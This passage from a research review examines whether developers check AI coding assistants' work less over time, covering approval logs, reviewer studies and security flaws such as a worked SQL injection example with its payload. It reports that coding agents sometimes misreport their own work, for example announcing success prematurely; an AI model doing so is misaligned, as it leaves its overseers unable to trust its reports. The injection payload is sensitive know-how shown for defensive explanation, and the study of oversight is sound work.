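Even if the decline is real, the testers may have stopped reading after fifty harmless prompts because nothing had gone wrong, or because the interruptions had tired them. The reason matters for the loop because fatigue should ease after a night's sleep, whereas trust that comes from a run of successes could carry over to the next day and keep growing.

Good evidence shows that checking an assistant's work is tiring. *When Help Hurts*, the CHI 2026 map's review of a conference paper by Fan, Liu and colleagues, describes an experiment with 60 participants and three Python tasks. It compared working without AI with three ways of using the same model: suggestions in the editor, a chat window and a structured form of prompting. With AI, participants finished faster, wrote more correct code and reported less workload.

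Their stress and fatigue nevertheless rose from task to task. To explain this, Fan and colleagues built an index of "verification load" from failed runs, the time before the code first compiled, the amount of rewriting, pauses and switches between activities. The index statistically accounted for part of the rise. That is consistent with checking wearing people out, but a difficult task could raise both the index and fatigue. Pauses could also reflect thinking, since participants in the agent experiment spent a smaller share of their time typing when they succeeded in fixing a silent defect. An interface designed to eliminate pauses might therefore reduce the time people spend thinking.

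*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), an experiment on understanding existing code, found that AI help increased workload at every level of experience. It attributes this to an extra task. People still have to understand the code, but they also have to compare the AI's output with their own understanding. Responsibility adds to this work. A participant interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) felt obliged to read the output "line by line" because they were accountable for it. Checking this much in the morning may lead such developers to check less by late afternoon.

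People may find working with agents more demanding and still read less of the code. In *The Vibe Paradox*, Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) used EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through scalp electrodes, to study 11 students. Each student spent 20 minutes working with GitHub Copilot Chat, a chat assistant, and 20 minutes with the agent in Cursor, a code editor. They used one tool on a project of their own and the other on a web application they had never seen.

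The researchers estimated mental load by dividing the strength of one brain rhythm at the front of the head by the strength of another further back. This ratio rises with demands on working memory. The typical ratio was roughly 30% higher with the agent than with the chat assistant, both on the students' own projects and on the unfamiliar application.

The researchers also recorded what the students looked at between prompts. With the agent, students read code in 29% of these intervals on their own projects and in 34% on the unfamiliar application. With the chat assistant, the figures were 73% and 62%. Agent users mostly looked at the running program instead, often without first reading the code or the agent's summary, and could easily miss a defect like the ignored refund that way.

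A second EEG measure, meant to show how drawn a person is to a task, stayed near neutral when students used the agent, even on their own projects. Students who used the agent on the unfamiliar application later reported more trust in AI than those who used it on their own code, though their results were not significantly better.

The EEG findings are tentative because the study had only 11 participants, and lost recordings left three people in one of the four combinations of tool and project. Schutz and colleagues therefore describe these data without testing them statistically. The two tools also used different default models. The difference in code reading is better supported, but it is a difference between tools rather than between the start and end of a session. The students may have read less because the agent made the edits for them, even without a run of successes to make them less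 careful. This supports the earlier objection that checking may be low from the start.

Letting an AI write the code does not always have this effect. *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 11 of the 16 people who let an AI write the program spent the checking stage examining the code by hand, partly to see whether it followed the approach they had in mind. The AI had helped them finish the earlier stages faster, which left more time for checking. People working without AI checked more often but for shorter periods.

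### Low stakes as an explanation

The participants in these experiments may have been responding sensibly to low stakes. No customer was going to use the code they wrote for Dissanayake and colleagues, and one participant said that the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they had put in less effort as a result. Anthropic's testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad command.

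This could explain a good part of the 13.6%. A tester who lets an agent wipe a practice environment might well stop it from wiping their own laptop. The explanation is less convincing for the missed silent defects, because participants made an extra check in 65 of the 71 cases. Those who knew they had cut corners could also have said they were unsure without any penalty, but most of those who missed a defect rated their confidence at 4 or 5.

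In the second round, participants' confidence in solutions that still contained a silent defect averaged 3.94. Believing that the agent is almost always right can be a good reason for confidence, but that defence is weaker here because participants had already used an agent that made mistakes and had seen how their own solutions fared.

Low stakes alone also can't explain a fall from 17% to 5%, because the stakes were the same throughout the session. If individual testers did become less careful, that was partly reasonable, since each harmless prompt is some evidence that the next will be harmless too. But even if all 50 prompts were safe, a tester could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 6% of the agent's commands were dangerous.

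On a real project, that would not be nearly enough. Suppose that reading a prompt takes ten seconds and always reveals a dangerous command, and that letting one through means ten hours of repair. By the reasoning in Lijo's example of the 352 drafts, a developer would have to see nearly 11,000 harmless prompts in a row before it made sense to stop reading them. Developers may have other grounds for trust, such as an agent's record with their colleagues, but one afternoon of harmless prompts is very little evidence that they can stop checking.

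An experimenter could test the low-stakes explanation by paying some participants a bonus for each defect or dangerous command they caught. If those participants still checked less as the session went on, indifference to the task would be a poor explanation. Neither Dissanayake and colleagues nor Anthropic reports offering such a bonus.

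## What acceptance and approval records show

Developers working on their own projects have to deal with the bugs they let through, so records of ordinary work largely avoid the low-stakes problem. Companies and researchers now hold millions of these records, covering which code developers kept, which actions they approved and when they stopped an agent. But a logged approval seldom shows whether the code should have been approved. The records mainly help test the first premise, that developers check less after an assistant appears to succeed. The studies based on them do not compare how often an agent objects to careful developers and to careless ones, so they do not test the agent's half of the loop.

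### What an acceptance rate measures

The acceptance rate is the share of an assistant's suggestions that the developer keeps when they are offered. It is easy to measure for code completion because the tool logs whether the developer presses the key to accept each one. In GitHub Copilot's early years, when it was mainly a completion tool, GitHub reported that developers accepted roughly 30% of its suggestions.

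Suppose that a share *q* of the suggestions are good, and that the developer accepts good ones at rate *a* and bad ones at rate *b*. Then

acceptance rate = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*.

Complacency would raise *b*. Better suggestions would raise *q*, and the total can come out the same, as these invented figures show.

| | At the start | Better suggestions | Laxer checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions that are good | 70% | 85% | 70% |
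| Good suggestions accepted | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Bad suggestions accepted | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Acceptance rate | 78% | 84% | 84% |
| Bad code as a share of what the developer keeps | 19% | 9% | 25% |

The acceptance rate rises from 78% to 84% whether the suggestions improve or developers check them less carefully. Better suggestions cut the share of accepted code that is bad by more than half, while laxer checking raises it by almost a third. Somebody has to examine the accepted code independently to tell which has happened.

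### How much agent code survives

A coding agent writes code, runs it and rewrites it, so there is no single suggestion to accept or ignore. Researchers can instead measure how much of the agent's code ends up in a commit, a version of the project that the developer saves. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) did this with almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. They replayed the agent's edits, tracked which lines it had written and compared the result with the commit.

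About 59% of the lines agents wrote reached a commit, up from 44% in the first release of the data in April 2026. The rise could reflect better code or weaker scrutiny, but the two releases also cover different people. The number of projects grew from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%.

Baumann and colleagues define vibe coding as sessions in which the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code. Developers kept 65% of the agent's code in these sessions, compared with 56% when developer and agent shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues caution that this gap, too, could come from better-targeted output or from less scrutiny. The definition may also contribute to the gap, because a developer who replaces much of the agent's code with their own moves the session out of the vibe-coding group.

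In the transcripts, users also corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of turns, where a turn is one user message and everything the agent does in reply. The rate was about the same in vibe coding, so developers who leave all the writing to an agent do not accept everything it produces. But developers don't object to defects they haven't noticed. The data also omit sessions whose output the developer threw away entirely, which makes the agents look more useful than they are.

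In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined the April release with logs from another tool, for a total of 20,574 sessions. They counted a breakdown between developer and agent only if the developer objected. The rate of breakdowns fell over time, which may mean that agents improved, but the rate would also fall if developers noticed fewer mistakes.

In about 23% of the breakdowns Tang and colleagues found, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by announcing success too early, and this share grew over time. These cases are especially relevant to complacency because a developer has to look beyond the agent's summary to catch them. Developers who rely on the summary would miss them, so the count would leave them out.

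### Auto-approval and interruptions

Records that track people's experience with a tool are more relevant to the first premise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those who had reached 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

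Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to stop the agent midway, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, auto-approval is a poor measure of complacency, because a developer can auto-approve actions and still supervise the work.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of attention than it seems. A developer who is asked to approve each command can redirect the agent by refusing one, but a developer who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt it. Some of the extra interruptions may therefore replace refusals. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Also, not every interruption is a check on the agent's work. People supplied missing context or a correction in 32% of cases, but in 17% they stopped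 Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% they already had enough help to continue on their own.

The comparison is also between different people. It covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and the report appeared five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have preferred auto-approval from the start. Tracking the same users from their first session to their 750th would show whether individuals changed.

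Better tools probably explain some of the change. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If the results did improve, intervening less would be calibrated reliance. However, Claude judged success from the sessions, where a silent defect would be hard to see.

People who know their subject also tend to have longer unsupervised runs. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and rated each user's expertise in the task. A novice's prompt typically led to about five actions, and an expert's to about twelve. Success was backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, in 15% of novices' sessions and 28–33% of sessions by users rated intermediate or higher.

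This fits skilled delegation better than carelessness, but the expertise rating is partly circular. Claude rated users partly by what they asked it to verify and who corrected whom, so people who checked well were more likely to count as experts. The result suggests that good supervisors delegate more, but it doesn't show whether delegating more affects how well they supervise.

The two sets of logs differ in how often the agent raises doubts. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. In SWE-chat, the agent asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. These questions are among the failure cues that deference would remove, but neither study relates them to how closely the user had been checking.

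### Permission prompts, plans and standing rules

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use. Most commands are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show that users approve prompts without checking them. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer looking only for danger would approve 99.9%. The 97% rate is worrying mainly because paid testers in Anthropic's experiment also approved most of the planted dangerous commands.

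When Claude Code presents a plan, users reject it 39% of the time. A rejection may only be a request for a small change, and people who ask for a plan presumably intend to read it. Still, the contrast suggests that developers examine some decisions more closely than others.

Two other sources also suggest that developers concentrate on whether the agent is building the right thing. In SWE-chat, finishing a plan accounts for 0.1% of the agent's recorded actions but about 15% of the last actions before a user interrupts. Of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 65% said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. This focus is a sensible use of limited attention, but it offers little protection against a command that deletes a database while carrying out a good plan.

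Many developers also approve commands in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% of users allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any command that runs code in a language such as Python. Allowing Python is nearly as broad as allowing everything, since a Python script can delete files or send them elsewhere. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, and 25% of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

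These rules also distort the approval rate. A session without prompts contributes no approvals or refusals, so the 97% covers only the decisions that people still make. If the rules removed only routine commands, the remaining prompts would be riskier on average, and an attentive user would refuse a larger share of them.

A broad rule poses little risk in a disposable copy of a project but much more on a laptop that holds customers' passwords, and Anthropic's figures do not separate the two cases.

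### Do reviewers become more lenient?

Pull requests leave a fuller record than permission prompts because the reviewer's verdict and comments stay attached to the code. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) introduced AIDev, a public collection of more than 456,000 pull requests opened by coding agents. Two later studies using this collection reached opposite conclusions about whether agents change how people review code.

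Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. They divided each person's reviews into ten equal stages and found that the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first to 42.4% in the last, while comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Over roughly the same months, the approval rate for human-written pull requests in the same projects fell, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

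Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload explains this better than well-founded trust, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But approvals and comments are linked anyway, since a reviewer who asks for changes has to say what is wrong, while an approval needs no comment. If agents submitted better code, even a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve more of it and comment less.

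Yu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's growing experience from that of time, since the agents were updated over the same period, and found that experience mattered more. This is hard to establish because reviewers gain experience as time passes, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews. They did not measure whether the agents' code improved, and they acknowledge that the rise in approvals could be rational if it did.

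Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 projects before and after agents arrived, along with 228 control developers who apparently had not been exposed to agents and whose projects had no agent activity. Reviews in the agent projects became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same happened in the control projects, and Awan concludes that the change reflects a wider trend in software development.

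The developers with agents also improved slightly on all three measures of testing, and their coding effort stayed about the same. The only large effect was that their pull request descriptions became 77% longer. Longer descriptions are weak evidence of diligence if an agent writes them, but Awan found no sign that developers had slackened in their own work.

This is the most direct test of the first premise in ordinary work, and its result counts against the premise. How strongly it does so depends on whether the control developers were working without AI. A project has no visible agent activity if nobody submits pull requests through an agent, but its developers may still use a chat assistant, or run an agent on their own computers and submit the result under their own names. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys that found 90% of developers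 had adopted AI tools in 2025 and over 70% used them daily in 2026.

Hidden use would shrink the measured effect. Let *T* be the change in reviewing that would have happened without AI, let *E* be the effect of AI on a developer in an agent project, and let *k* be the fraction of that effect that also reached the controls. Awan's method subtracts one group's change from the other's:

(*T* + *E*) − (*T* + *kE*) = (1 − *k*)*E*.

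If AI made reviewers approve 10 percentage points more often and *k* were 0.9, the comparison would show a difference of only one point. The large effect on descriptions shows that the two groups differed in their exposure to agents, but hidden AI use could change how people review without changing the descriptions they write. The result therefore rules out a large effect of working in a project with visible agents, beyond any effect AI already had on both groups.

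### A company that doubled its output

AI could change reviewing for everyone at once. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. They analysed the work of 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was opening 44 pull requests a month, up from 21.

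Human review did not keep up as the total number of pull requests roughly tripled. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, so the number that no person reviewed must have grown about ninefold. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have given about as many detailed reviews as before and approved much of the extra work with little scrutiny. That pattern fits overload better than a gradual loss of vigilance after a run of successes.

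Reviewers did not go easier on AI-written code either. A study by He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. Those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to receive a human review, and after the mandate they received about 9% more human comments. This conflicts with the pattern Yu and colleagues describe in open-source projects.

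It also suggests another reason for caution about Awan's controls. A change that appears among both AI users and non-users can still be an effect of AI. After June 2025, automated reviewers examined 82% of the company's pull requests, whether or not the author had used AI that month. Comparing AI users with non-users there would have shown little difference in automated review, even though AI had transformed how code was reviewed.

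The best evidence that the reduced checking was harmless is that reverts, which undo earlier changes, did not become a larger share of pull requests. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the weeks after merging AI-written code. Both figures should have risen if many more serious and obvious defects had been getting through.

Both measures depend on somebody noticing the defect, so they are much less informative about silent ones. Rapid growth can also hide a problem, because reverts of last month's work are measured as a share of this month's larger total. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold as use of AI increased, compared with 1.8-fold for pull requests overall, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but do not rule out a slower decline.

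### What developers report about themselves

Surveys can cover checks that logs don't record, such as reading code closely before approving it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 50% of developers admitted that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. These developers knew they were skipping a check and did so to save time, which is different from believing that the agent is always right.

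The survey also offers a test of whether reliance is calibrated, meaning that people supervise an agent more closely when its mistakes would do more harm. Respondents rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in ratings, and differences between activities about 2%. Most of the rest could not be attributed to either, and some of it may reflect sensible adjustments that vary from person to person. Still, 39% gave agents high autonomy in security and compliance work, not far below the 53% in testing.

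Developers of safety-critical systems, whose failures could cause physical, medical or operational harm, were more likely than others to say they approved actions without looking closely. This was true of six of the seven types of action in the survey. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action this way, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

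In the survey, developers who gave agents more autonomy were no more likely to protect themselves in other ways, such as restricting the agent's access or requiring a warning before risky actions. This is some of the clearest evidence for complacency in ordinary work, but it relies on what people remember and admit. The survey was also done only once, so it cannot show that anyone's checking declined.

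Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) asked more directly about change in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*. Of the agent users in their survey, 68% agreed that they became willing to let AI tools do more work as they gained experience with them. This willingness may grow because the tools have proved reliable. Most agent users also worried about relying on AI too much, so their growing willingness does not come from ignorance of the risk.

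To relate trust to usage, Ververs and colleagues built an index of each. The usage index combines how long people have used AI tools with how often they use coding agents, with frequency counted double. The trust index averages four opinions, including whether AI makes the person more productive and whether they trust it more than themselves on many tasks. Another of the four is the statement about delegating more with experience, so some association with usage is almost guaranteed. Neither index measures whether developers check the AI's code, so a developer could score high on both while reading every line.

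Developers can also misjudge their own experience with AI. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, which Wu and colleagues summarise, experienced open-source developers believed that AI had made them faster, but they took 19% longer. The trial used the tools of early 2025. At the company He and colleagues studied, developers produced about 1.5 times as many pull requests at their later level of AI use, on a cautious estimate. But if developers can misjudge something as noticeable as their own speed, their reports of how carefully they check also deserve some doubt.

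### Less checking or different checking

If developers have only changed how they supervise, they should still catch the same kinds of problem, but at different checks. This seems true of mistakes about what to build. Developers reject many plans, object in almost half of turns and interrupt more as they gain experience, even as they stop approving individual steps.

This is less true of commands and finished code. Watching an agent's output may catch a dangerous command, but often only after it has run. At the company with the output target, automated reviewers took over much of the checking from people. Anthropic also found some human involvement in 87% of the actions that agents took on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex ones. Human oversight was therefore less common where the work was harder to judge, though this need not be carelessness, because approving every step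 of a long task is impractical.

Whether that amounts to complacency depends on how many defects got through and how much harm they caused, and none of these studies measured either directly. The role of past success is even less certain. The two sources that track experience most closely are Anthropic's account records and the reviews that Yu and colleagues analysed, and better agents or differences between users could partly explain the patterns in both.

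A company could settle much of this with a random audit. Each month, experienced engineers would closely review a small sample of merged changes without knowing who had approved them or whether an agent had written them. Developers would be showing complacency if they let more defects through as they gained experience with an agent, while the agent's error rate held steady or fell more slowly than their checking did.

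## Security flaws in code written with assistants

Insecure code usually does what the developer asked, passes its functional tests and shows no sign of a problem. A developer who waits for something to go wrong will rarely find a security flaw, so security is a good test of how closely people check an assistant's work.

Suppose an online shop lets customers look up their orders by email address. An assistant might build the database query by joining pieces of text:

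```
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '" + email + "'")
```

A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` instead of an address changes the meaning of the query. Its condition is now true of every order, so the visitor sees everybody's. Programmers call this SQL injection, after the language of the query. The safe version sends the address separately:

```
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = ?", (email,))
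```

The database now treats whatever the visitor types as an address, and this one matches no orders. Both versions return the same orders for a genuine customer, so an ordinary test passes either way. An address with an apostrophe, such as o'brien@example.com, would crash the unsafe version, but few developers would think to try one.

Researchers have studied security flaws to support three claims: that assistants write insecure code, that developers miss the flaws, and that developers miss more of them the longer they use an assistant. Testing an assistant alone can show the first. The second requires an experiment with people, and the third requires following them for weeks or months. Missed flaws support the loop's premise that poor checking makes an assistant look better than it is. Only a rising miss rate would support its other premise, that success leads developers to check less.

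### Copilot's suggestions in 2021

*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) tested the security of code suggested by GitHub Copilot, which was then in preview. The researchers wrote 89 unfinished programs, each stopping where an obvious completion could introduce a known type of flaw, and asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each. They checked the results with CodeQL, a program that scans code for known flaws, or by hand where CodeQL could not decide. About 40% of the 1,689 completed programs were vulnerable.

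Copilot ranked its suggestions, and a hurried developer would probably take the top one. That suggestion was vulnerable in 24 of the 54 scenarios in the main set. Three of the scenarios involved database queries, and 33 of the 57 completions for those three allowed SQL injection.

Pearce and colleagues deliberately chose risky situations, so their 40% is not the rate for everyday code. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) reports that another team found certain flaws in only about 2% of Copilot's answers to HumanEval, a set of general programming problems. Pearce and colleagues also looked for only one type of flaw per scenario and did not check whether the program worked. Code that updated a record it should have deleted could still count as safe.

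The surrounding code made a large difference to the security of Copilot's completions, because Copilot continued in the same style, whether that style was safe or not. In one scenario, Copilot had to write code to check whether a user was a moderator, and 11 of its 22 completions wrote a password or similar secret into the code. When the file already loaded its database credentials from outside the code, as good practice requires, only 1 of 22 did so.

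Later versions of Copilot seem to make fewer insecure suggestions. In a 2023 replication, *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code*, the share fell from 36.54% to 27.25%, according to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024). But neither test involved a developer, who might have rejected or repaired the bad suggestions.

### Two user studies that disagree

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) compared 33 people who used an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model with 14 who worked without one. Most were students, and both groups could search the web. They had up to two hours for a set of short tasks, five of which counted in the results.

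| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting a message | 21% | 43% |
| Signing a message | 3% | 21% |
| Opening files in one permitted folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Adding a student to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Formatting a number in C | 21% | 14% |

On the database task, 36% of people with the assistant wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of those without. The result for C was inconclusive, partly because some participants solved an easier problem than the one assigned. On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the control group rated theirs.

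One participant's attempt at the signing task shows how a developer can fix a visible error but leave a security flaw that causes no error. The assistant's code lacked an import statement, so it failed to run. The participant worked out the problem from the error message, fixed it and wrote tests of whether the code worked. When the tests passed, the participant submitted the code, which was still insecure.

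The control group had only 14 people, so the 7% who left the database open to injection was one person. When Perry and colleagues combined the tasks and adjusted for security training, student status and programming experience, the assistant's effect fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.056). The study is good evidence that people submit an assistant's flaws without noticing them, but weaker evidence of how much worse they do with an assistant than without one.

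Sandoval and colleagues found a much smaller effect, if any. They gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping-list program in C. Half the students, chosen at random, received suggestions from a less powerful Codex model as they typed. Three of the researchers read every submission together, without knowing which group it came from, and counted the flaws.

In the study by Sandoval and colleagues, severe flaws were slightly less common per line of code in the group with the assistant. The study's best-known figure, 10%, is the largest increase the researchers were prepared to tolerate. They could rule out a larger increase among functions that compiled (*p* = 0.04), but narrowly failed to do so among functions that also passed their tests (*p* = 0.06), where silent defects would be. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* misreports this limit as a measured 10% increase.

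The result also depends on whether flaws are counted in total or per function. Students with the assistant produced 204 functions that compiled, with 451 severe flaws, while the control group produced 139, with 290 severe flaws. The assistant group therefore had 56% more severe flaws in total, but only about 6% more per function. The total matters to somebody who has to defend the finished program, though a program also has to be finished to be of much use.

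### Why the results differ

Both studies relied mostly on students, so the participants explain little of the disagreement. The tasks probably explain more, since Perry and colleagues found no clear harm on their own C task. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) also attribute the difference to task and language in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*.

In the Python and JavaScript tasks, security often depended on a single choice, such as which library to use or how to build a query, and the assistant tended to choose badly. People who looked for an answer themselves sometimes found the safe method, as on the folder task. In C, nearly every function is a chance to mishandle memory, and students made such mistakes with or without the assistant. Students who had the assistant wrote about 60% of their code by hand and introduced 63% of the flaws themselves. The assistant's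 code was about as insecure as their own, so accepting it without much thought had little effect on security.

The tools and conditions differed too. Perry and colleagues' participants could request a whole solution and paste it in, while Sandoval and colleagues' students received short completions and had tests and two weeks to work with. Perry and colleagues measured the share of answers that were insecure, while Sandoval and colleagues measured flaws per line. Both studies were too small to estimate the effect precisely, so the true effects may be closer together than the reported results.

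### Participants who trusted the assistant less

In Perry and colleagues' AI group, people who wrote secure answers trusted the assistant less than those who wrote insecure ones. On the folder task, they rated its ability to write secure code 1.5 on average, compared with 4.0 among those whose answers were insecure. On the signing task, the averages were 1.0 and 3.5. However, only four people in the group solved the folder task securely, and only one solved the signing task securely.

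People who reached secure answers did more of the work themselves, and 87% of secure answers involved significant edits to the assistant's code. Participants made 4.6 requests per task on average, often adding information or changing the kind of request. Those who supplied parts of the program's structure, such as helper functions, were more likely to produce secure code. Others repeatedly used the assistant's last answer as the next prompt and often accepted the result. This approach was much less common among secure answers.

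Some participants also changed the temperature, which controls how varied a model's answers are. On the encryption task, 20% of those who changed it gave an insecure answer, compared with 70% of those who did not. The setting itself may have helped, or the people who changed it may have been the ones who kept experimenting instead of taking the first answer.

Low trust may have made these participants more careful, or their knowledge of security may explain both the low trust and the care. Someone who already knows about SQL injection will distrust a badly built query and be able to fix it. On the database task, participants with security experience copied about 7% of the assistant's outputs, compared with 25% for the others. If knowledge matters more than trust, telling novices to be more suspicious will achieve little unless they also learn what to look for.

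### Professionals with a coding agent

In the more recent *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software developers about security, then watched 14 of them work with Gemini CLI, a coding agent running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks did not mention security, but each involved a decision that affected it.

According to the main account of the results, none of the 14 developers mentioned security in their first prompt, although they had just been discussing it. According to another passage, 12 left it out. Only two developers caught a flaw that the task had not pointed out. One noticed that the agent's code for updating a profile took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and it raised a type of attack the developer had not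 considered.

The study had no control group, so it cannot show that these developers would have done better without an agent. Low stakes may also have contributed to the missed flaws. One developer was satisfied with the result but said that "in actual job life, I wouldn't be". Still, the study showed that professionals missed flaws while using a current style of working, which the student experiments could not establish. Bappy and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Serafini and colleagues in which developers often trusted insecure suggestions, such as hashing with the broken MD5 algorithm.

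Baumann and colleagues found a similar pattern in public projects when they ran a security scanner on commits in their collection of agent sessions. Vibe-coded commits, in which the agent wrote nearly everything, introduced vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of human-only commits and 3.2 times the rate of commits that developer and agent wrote together. These figures imply that the rate for jointly written commits was only about 20% higher than for human-only commits. Developers who write some of the code may catch more of the agent's mistakes, but they may also work on different projects or know more about security.

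### Working code and secure code

Benchmarks that score function and security separately show how large the gap between the two can be. Jha and colleagues cite a study of AI-generated configuration files for cloud services in which more than 90% of the files would deploy but fewer than 10% complied with the security rules. They also cite an audit of 200 vibe-coded applications that found at least one vulnerability in more than 90% of them. The audit's figure is less informative because a whole application can easily contain one flaw, and the figure comes with no comparison to applications that people wrote themselves.

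Correcting an agent once may not help for long. *PRECEPT* (2026) tested Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code, all running the same model, Qwen3.6, on Python tasks with separate tests for function and security. The researchers started from tasks where all three agents had written working but insecure code. They showed each agent the security tests it had failed, had it repair the code and gave it further tasks. Agents that had repaired a type of flaw later introduced the same type again. A developer who has just watched an agent fix an injection flaw therefore has little reason to assume that the next query it writes will be secure.

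An uncaught flaw can also lead to more flaws. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that the security of new code can fall sharply when the existing code is insecure. Agents read a project's code to learn its conventions, so they may copy an unsafe query when they write the next one. Sandoval and colleagues saw this on a smaller scale in 2022, when students made a particular memory error and the assistant then often suggested the same error elsewhere in the file.

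This is a feedback loop that runs through the code rather than through anyone's complacency. It can occur even if the agent has no information about whether the developer has been checking and objects as often as before. The loop makes a lapse in checking more harmful, because the agent's later changes become more likely to contain a flaw even if the developer returns to careful review.

It is hard to tell from these studies whether newer models write safer code. Copilot improved between the original test and its replication, but the later experiments used other models on other tasks, so comparing Copilot's 40% with the 90% from the audit of applications doesn't reveal a trend. Better models may well make fewer security mistakes, and the strongest models of late 2026 are well ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A fair comparison would give old and new models the same tasks and measure what share of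 the working code is secure.

### Code that an AI revises repeatedly

A coding agent may revise its work several times before a developer sees it. To test how this affects security, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (*Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, 2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o ten pieces of C and Java code that had passed a security review. They asked it to improve each piece ten times in a row, with no human review in between.

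The average number of vulnerabilities rose from 2.1 in the first round to 6.2 in the last three. Requests for new features introduced 158 vulnerabilities in total, requests for speed introduced 124, and vague requests to make the code better introduced 67. Even requests to improve security introduced 38. In one case, GPT-4o made a function faster by removing the check that kept it within its allotted memory. A function like that still works on ordinary input, so a functional test could easily miss the change.

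The design exaggerates the problem because it starts with code that has no known flaws, which can only get worse. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) report more mixed results in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*. Of 96 sequences of revisions by GPT-4o, 43.7% had more flaws after ten rounds than at the start, and the rest had the same number or fewer. With explicit instructions to strengthen security, 28.6% still got worse. They saw the same general pattern in two other models.

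When they also scanned the code after each round and rejected any revision that introduced a flaw the scanner could detect, the rate of hidden security losses rose from 12.5% to 20.8%. A scanner looks for known bad patterns, so it may miss the problem when a model deletes a function that checks users' input.

Such blind spots explain why scanning failed to help, but not why the result was worse than without scanning. Perhaps when its code was rejected, the model made other changes that the scanner could not detect, or perhaps the difference was partly chance. Developers may take a clean scan as evidence of safety and not check the code more closely.

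Repeated revision can also improve code. *Detect--Repair--Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examined a limited number of rounds in which a model found a flaw, repaired it and had the repair checked. This could produce more code that was both secure and correct, most clearly when the repair was confined to one file. Across a whole project, later rounds often dealt with the side effects of earlier repairs. Keeping each revision small and having a check that can detect the flaw therefore matter more than the number of revisions.

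These experiments show what can happen when nobody reads the intermediate versions, but they do not measure how much a developer would catch by reading only the final version, which is closer to how people use agents.

### Do people miss more flaws over time?

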